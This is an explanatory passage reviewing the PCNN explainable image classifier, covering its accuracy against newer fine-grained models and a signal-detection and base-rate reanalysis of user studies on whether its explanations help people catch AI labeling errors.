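By late 2026, specialized models were much more accurate than PCNN on birds and dogs. Venkataramanan and colleagues report accuracies of 92.8% on birds and 95.1% on dogs for their system, FG-LUPI. During training, a teacher network receives each photograph with a written description of the animal. A student network learns to imitate the teacher from the photographs alone, so it needs no text after training. FG-LUPI uses 448 × 448 pixel images, and larger images preserve more of the fine detail that separates species.

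General-purpose models have also caught up. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. They fine-tuned the models to name the class, and also trained a linear classifier on the models' internal image features, ignoring their written answers.

| System | CUB-200 (%) | Cars-196 (%) | Dogs-120 (%) |
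|---|---|---|---|
| C × S (2024) | 88.59 | 91.06 | 86.31 |
| OPAL, explainable, ConvNeXt-Base network | 86.3 | 91.4 | 90.2 |
| Vision-language model, answer in words | 85.60 | 90.55 | 86.49 |
| Vision-language model, linear classifier on features | 91.65 | 94.30 | 90.50 |
| FG-LUPI | 92.8 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Best specialized models listed by Yu and colleagues | 93.10 | 97.10 | 97.30 |

A linear classifier on general-purpose features now beats C × S on all three test sets without using nearest neighbors or a second network. FG-LUPI does worse than C × S on cars, but the best specialized model for cars beats C × S by six points.

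PCNN compares more favorably with other explainable models, at least on birds. OPAL assigns each class its own fixed set of part prototypes and shows which region of the photograph matched each one. Its best bird accuracy across nine networks of different types and sizes was 86.9%, below PCNN's 88.59%. However, OPAL produced a larger gain than PCNN from a lower starting point. It added 8.2 points to the plain ResNet-50 of Carretero and colleagues, which scored only 72.6% on birds.

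Some general-purpose models still confuse closely related species when they answer in words. Yu and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions about birds, the open model InternVL3 chose the right class of animal 99.76% of the time and the right genus 90.75% of the time, but the right species within a genus only 61.18% of the time. The species questions resemble the choices PCNN leaves to S, such as telling one tern species from another.

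General-purpose models may also be able to do S's job without special training. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), a vision-language model saw five example pictures from each of ten classes, with the real names hidden, and had to match new pictures to them. It got 84.4% of the birds and 99.7% of the cars right. S also chooses among ten classes, which is much easier than choosing among 200, but its ten are harder to tell apart because C picks the classes most easily confused with the query.

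*PinPoint* (2026) describes a re-ranker that works much like S. It gives a vision-language model the query, an instruction and one candidate image, and asks whether the candidate is relevant. As in S, a sigmoid produces the candidate's score, here from the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". The model wasn't trained for this task, whereas S was. *PinPoint* uses the re-ranker for image search, so its results don't establish how well such a model would re-rank bird species. *Efficient Vocabulary-Free Fine-Grained Visual Recognition in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) builds its list of candidate classes from the labels of an image's nearest neighbors, whereas PCNN starts with the candidates and looks for a neighbor from each.

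PCNN can in principle be added to any of the stronger classifiers, so its 88.59% accuracy isn't a limit on the method. But NTS-Net, the best bird classifier that Nguyen and colleagues tried, started at 87.04% and gained almost nothing from PCNN. To improve a classifier that starts at 92% or 93%, the comparator would probably need much better features than a ResNet-50's.

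## What the user studies found

Users who saw PCNN explanations rejected wrong bird labels more than twice as often as users who saw top-1 examples, but they also rejected correct labels more often. They caught more wrong labels partly because they judged better and partly because they were more willing to reject labels in general. That willingness helped in the study, where about half the labels were wrong, but it would lower users' accuracy with an AI that is right almost nine times out of ten.

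### The bird study

Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay users at their institution for an accept/reject task. They randomly sampled 300 bird images that C × S had labeled correctly and 300 it had mislabeled, and each user judged 30. The instructions introduced the AI as a robot called Sam and asked users to compare the query image with five photographs before deciding whether Sam was right.

One group saw five photographs of the predicted species, and the other saw a PCNN explanation. Both groups answered the same question, for example, "Is this bird a Caspian Tern?"

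| | Top-1 examples | PCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 33 | 27 |
| Wrong labels rejected (%) | 22.28 | 49.31 |
| Right labels accepted (%) | 90.99 | 79.78 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 54.55 | 64.58 |

Users with top-1 examples did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. PCNN users still missed half of the AI's errors. Within each group, scores on wrong labels had a standard deviation of 15 to 17 points. The gap in overall accuracy between the two groups is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than four times its standard error (calculated from the published spreads).

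The ten-point gap slightly overstates the benefit. By chance, 53% of the labels shown to the top-1 group were wrong (525 of 990), compared with 50% for the PCNN group (404 of 810). Users found wrong labels harder, so this lowered the top-1 group's overall score. If half the labels in each group had been wrong, the published averages imply scores of 56.6% for the top-1 group and 64.5% for the PCNN group, a gap of about 7.9 points.

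### Better judgment or more doubt

A person can catch more errors just by saying No more often. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this from a real improvement in telling right labels from wrong ones. In this theory, each label gives the viewer an impression of how well it fits the picture, and the viewer accepts the label if that impression is stronger than a personal cutoff. The impressions from right and wrong labels follow two overlapping bell curves, with right labels making a stronger impression on average.

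Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The bias, c, shows where the cutoff lies. If H is the share of right labels a group accepts and F the share of wrong labels it accepts, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. A negative c means a leaning toward Yes.

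These figures are calculated from the published group averages. Users shown top-1 examples accepted 91.0% of correct labels and 77.7% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of d′ = 1.340 − 0.763 = 0.58. Users shown PCNN explanations accepted 79.8% of correct labels and 50.7% of wrong ones, which gives d′ = 0.834 − 0.017 = 0.82. The response bias was −1.05 with top-1 examples and −0.43 with PCNN. PCNN users were therefore better at telling right labels from wrong ones and less inclined to accept labels overall.

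If the top-1 users had kept their sensitivity but adopted the PCNN group's bias, they would have scored 60.4% on an equal mix of labels, up from 56.6%. The change in bias would therefore account for 3.8 points of the 7.9-point gain, leaving 4.1 for sensitivity. Changing sensitivity first and bias second assigns 2.8 points to sensitivity and 5.1 to bias. Better sensitivity thus accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gain. Becoming more doubtful could not alone have produced all of it, because with a d′ of 0.58 the top-1 group could score at most about 61% on an equal mix, whatever its bias.

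The gain in sensitivity is less certain than the gain in accuracy. With so few users, the difference of 0.24 has a standard error of roughly 0.13 to 0.18, so chance could explain it. Group averages also hide differences between users, so calculating sensitivity from each user's answers might give a different result.

Nguyen and colleagues later added a second user study, on Dogs-120, for a 2024 workshop. Users' overall accuracy rose from 63.55% with top-1 examples to 69.21% with PCNN, a little over half the gain on birds. In their conference slides, they state that users became significantly better at spotting AI errors on both datasets. This is encouraging because nearest neighbors had made users less accurate on dog images in 2021. But overall accuracy can rise simply because users reject more of the AI's answers, so these figures don't establish that users became better at telling similar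 breeds apart.

### When the AI is usually right

C × S labels 88.59% of the bird test images correctly, so users would see far fewer wrong labels in practice than the participants did. The next table applies the two groups' published rates to 1,000 typical images, about 886 labeled correctly and 114 incorrectly.

| Per 1,000 bird images | Top-1 examples | PCNN | Accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|
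| Right labels accepted | 806 | 707 | 886 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 25 | 56 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 831 | 763 | 886 |

Top-1 users would be right about 83% of the time and PCNN users about 76%, while someone who always said Yes without looking at the photographs would be right 88.59% of the time. PCNN users would catch 31 more errors than top-1 users but would also reject 99 more correct labels. Only about 24% of rejections would be justified in either group.

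If p is the share of labels that are right, the two kinds of explanation lead to equal accuracy when

p × (0.9099 − 0.7978) = (1 − p) × (0.4931 − 0.2228).

This gives p = 0.71, so PCNN beats top-1 examples only when the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. Accepting every label also beats PCNN above about 71%, and rejecting every label beats it below about 39%. PCNN users therefore do better than both of these strategies only when the AI's accuracy is between those two points.

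These calculations assume that people would behave the same way whatever the mix of correct and incorrect labels, which is probably not true. Someone who uses a reliable AI for a week may trust it more and accept more labels of both kinds. The study showed each person only 30 images and used a single mix, so it can't show how large this change would be.

Plain accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though one is often worse than the other. With an AI as accurate as C × S, PCNN is the better choice if accepting a wrong label does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could well be true where a rejection only sends the photograph to an expert.

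PCNN may also suit labels that are already in doubt, for example because the classifier's confidence is low. Errors are more common among these labels, so the mix of correct and incorrect ones would be closer to the mix in the study. However, people also find these images hardest, and in the group's 2022 study, users with kNN examples did barely better than guessing on them. PCNN still needs to be tested on such cases separately.

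Nguyen and colleagues warn against letting PCNN reduce users' confidence so much that their decisions suffer, especially when time is short and the stakes are high. The base-rate calculation suggests that, with a reliable classifier, even ordinary users with plenty of time could lose more by doubting right answers than they gain by catching wrong ones.

### What else could explain the result

Unlike the top-1 screen, the PCNN screen names and shows four other species, and it has only one photograph of the predicted species instead of five. A user might reject "Caspian Tern" after noticing that the Elegant Tern has a thinner bill, or merely because the screen lists other possible answers. Nguyen and colleagues credit both the variety of the pictures and the alternative labels, but the study can't separate their effects. Adding a group that saw only the five names, or one that saw the photographs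 of the other species without names, would help distinguish them.

The published averages combine errors for which the true species is among the five photographs with errors for which it isn't. Comparing the two would also be useful. If users reject wrong labels mainly because they recognize the right bird, they should do much better when it is shown. If they do equally well in both cases, the photographs are mostly making them suspicious.

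The study also has no group that saw only the AI's label. In the 2022 study, users who saw only the label were about as accurate on birds (65.50%) as the PCNN users in this study, and even the 2022 kNN group scored ten percentage points higher than this study's top-1 group.

These scores aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 participants had passed a screening test, saw extra photographs of the predicted species, and judged other classifiers' labels. The errors that C × S makes may also be harder to spot, because the comparator has already corrected many of those in which the closest photograph looked wrong. Still, the bird study shows only that PCNN is better than top-1 examples for catching errors, not that it is better than showing no examples.

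The participants were volunteers. Nguyen and colleagues kept data only from people who finished all 30 images, but did not screen out careless participants, whose answers would add noise to both groups and could lower their scores. The group sizes are also unclear, with 33 and 27 users in the main text but 35 and 25 in the appendix. The 990 and 810 recorded answers, at 30 per person, match the main text.

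A second, more important inconsistency concerns the confidence scores. According to the appendix, the researchers hid the classes' scores to avoid bias, yet the sample screens show a score for the top label. On one screen, Sam guessed Painted Bunting "with 10% confidence", and another gives 100% for an Indigo Bunting. Perhaps the researchers hid only the scores of the rival classes. A user who saw 10% still had a good reason to say No without looking at the photographs. Sample screens for both groups include such scores, so the scores don't easily explain the gap between the groups, but some of the users' ability to tell right labels from wrong ones may come from the scores rather than the photographs.

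### Other ways to make users look harder

Before the final version of PCNN appeared, Nguyen and colleagues tested another remedy for over-reliance in their 2024 study with machine-learning experts. They compared ordinary CHM-Corr explanations with an interactive version that let users choose which patches the classifier used. Users still had to judge the original label. In one example, the classifier labeled a Cardinal as a Summer Tanager when it used only body patches, but changed its answer to Cardinal when the user added the beak.

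Over 1,400 decisions, users were 72.68% accurate with the ordinary explanations and 73.57% accurate with the interactive ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Users tried about two new selections per image, but this hardly changed how often they accepted right labels (85.21% and 86.79%) or rejected wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because the birds are mostly large and centered, so the classifier usually focuses on the right region already, and because redirecting it when it is wrong often fails to produce the right answer.

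The results become more relevant to PCNN when divided by what the classifier did after the user intervened.

| Original label | What happened to the label | Users who judged the original correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80 |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.21 |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.11 |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.43 |

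Users rejected the original label more often when they had seen the classifier give a different answer, whether or not the original was right. When the original was wrong, they rejected it almost as often after seeing another wrong answer as after seeing the correct one. This resembles the pattern in the PCNN study and supports the idea that an alternative label creates doubt partly just by being shown. But the evidence is indirect, because the classifier may change its answer more easily on images that already looked doubtful.

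The experts in this study scored higher than the PCNN users, and their sensitivity, calculated the same way, was about 1.3 with either version. But this doesn't show that patch-by-patch explanations are better than PCNN, because the experts knew more about AI and judged a different classifier's labels with the help of colored boxes.

A third approach is to choose better examples from the predicted class, which may raise less doubt about correct labels. Ford and Keane chose their typical Kannada digits with Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection, which combines kNN with a measure of how much each feature contributed to the network's decision. In the ratings, these examples raised doubt about wrong labels but hardly any about right ones. PCNN had a larger effect on wrong labels but also made users reject more right ones. The two experiments used different images and different measures of trust,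 so only a direct comparison could show which method gives the better trade-off. The methods could also be combined by showing one typical photograph from each probable class.

Nguyen and colleagues present their result as consistent with earlier findings that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. That claim is too general to describe their own research, since in 2022 they found that kNN examples increased over-reliance on AI in bird classification.

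### From photographs to language models

In their 2025 slides, Nguyen and colleagues propose two ways to extend the idea to language models and vision-language models. One is to show users contrasting evidence, in text and pictures, behind a model's answer. The other, which resembles C × S, is to have the model give an answer and then reconsider it by comparing the evidence for and against it.

Adapting PCNN to language models would require a new source of alternatives, because open-ended questions have no fixed list of possible answers. A system would first have to generate plausible alternatives and then find evidence for each. Weak alternatives would make the original answer look better than it is, while persuasive but false ones could lead users to reject a correct answer.

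In his 2025 doctoral dissertation at Auburn under Anh Nguyen, *Transforming the black-box decision-making of AI models into explain-then-answer processes*, Giang Nguyen restructures vision networks and large language models so that they produce an explanation before they answer. This is meant to let people inspect and correct the reasoning. The abstract doesn't mention evidence for rival answers.
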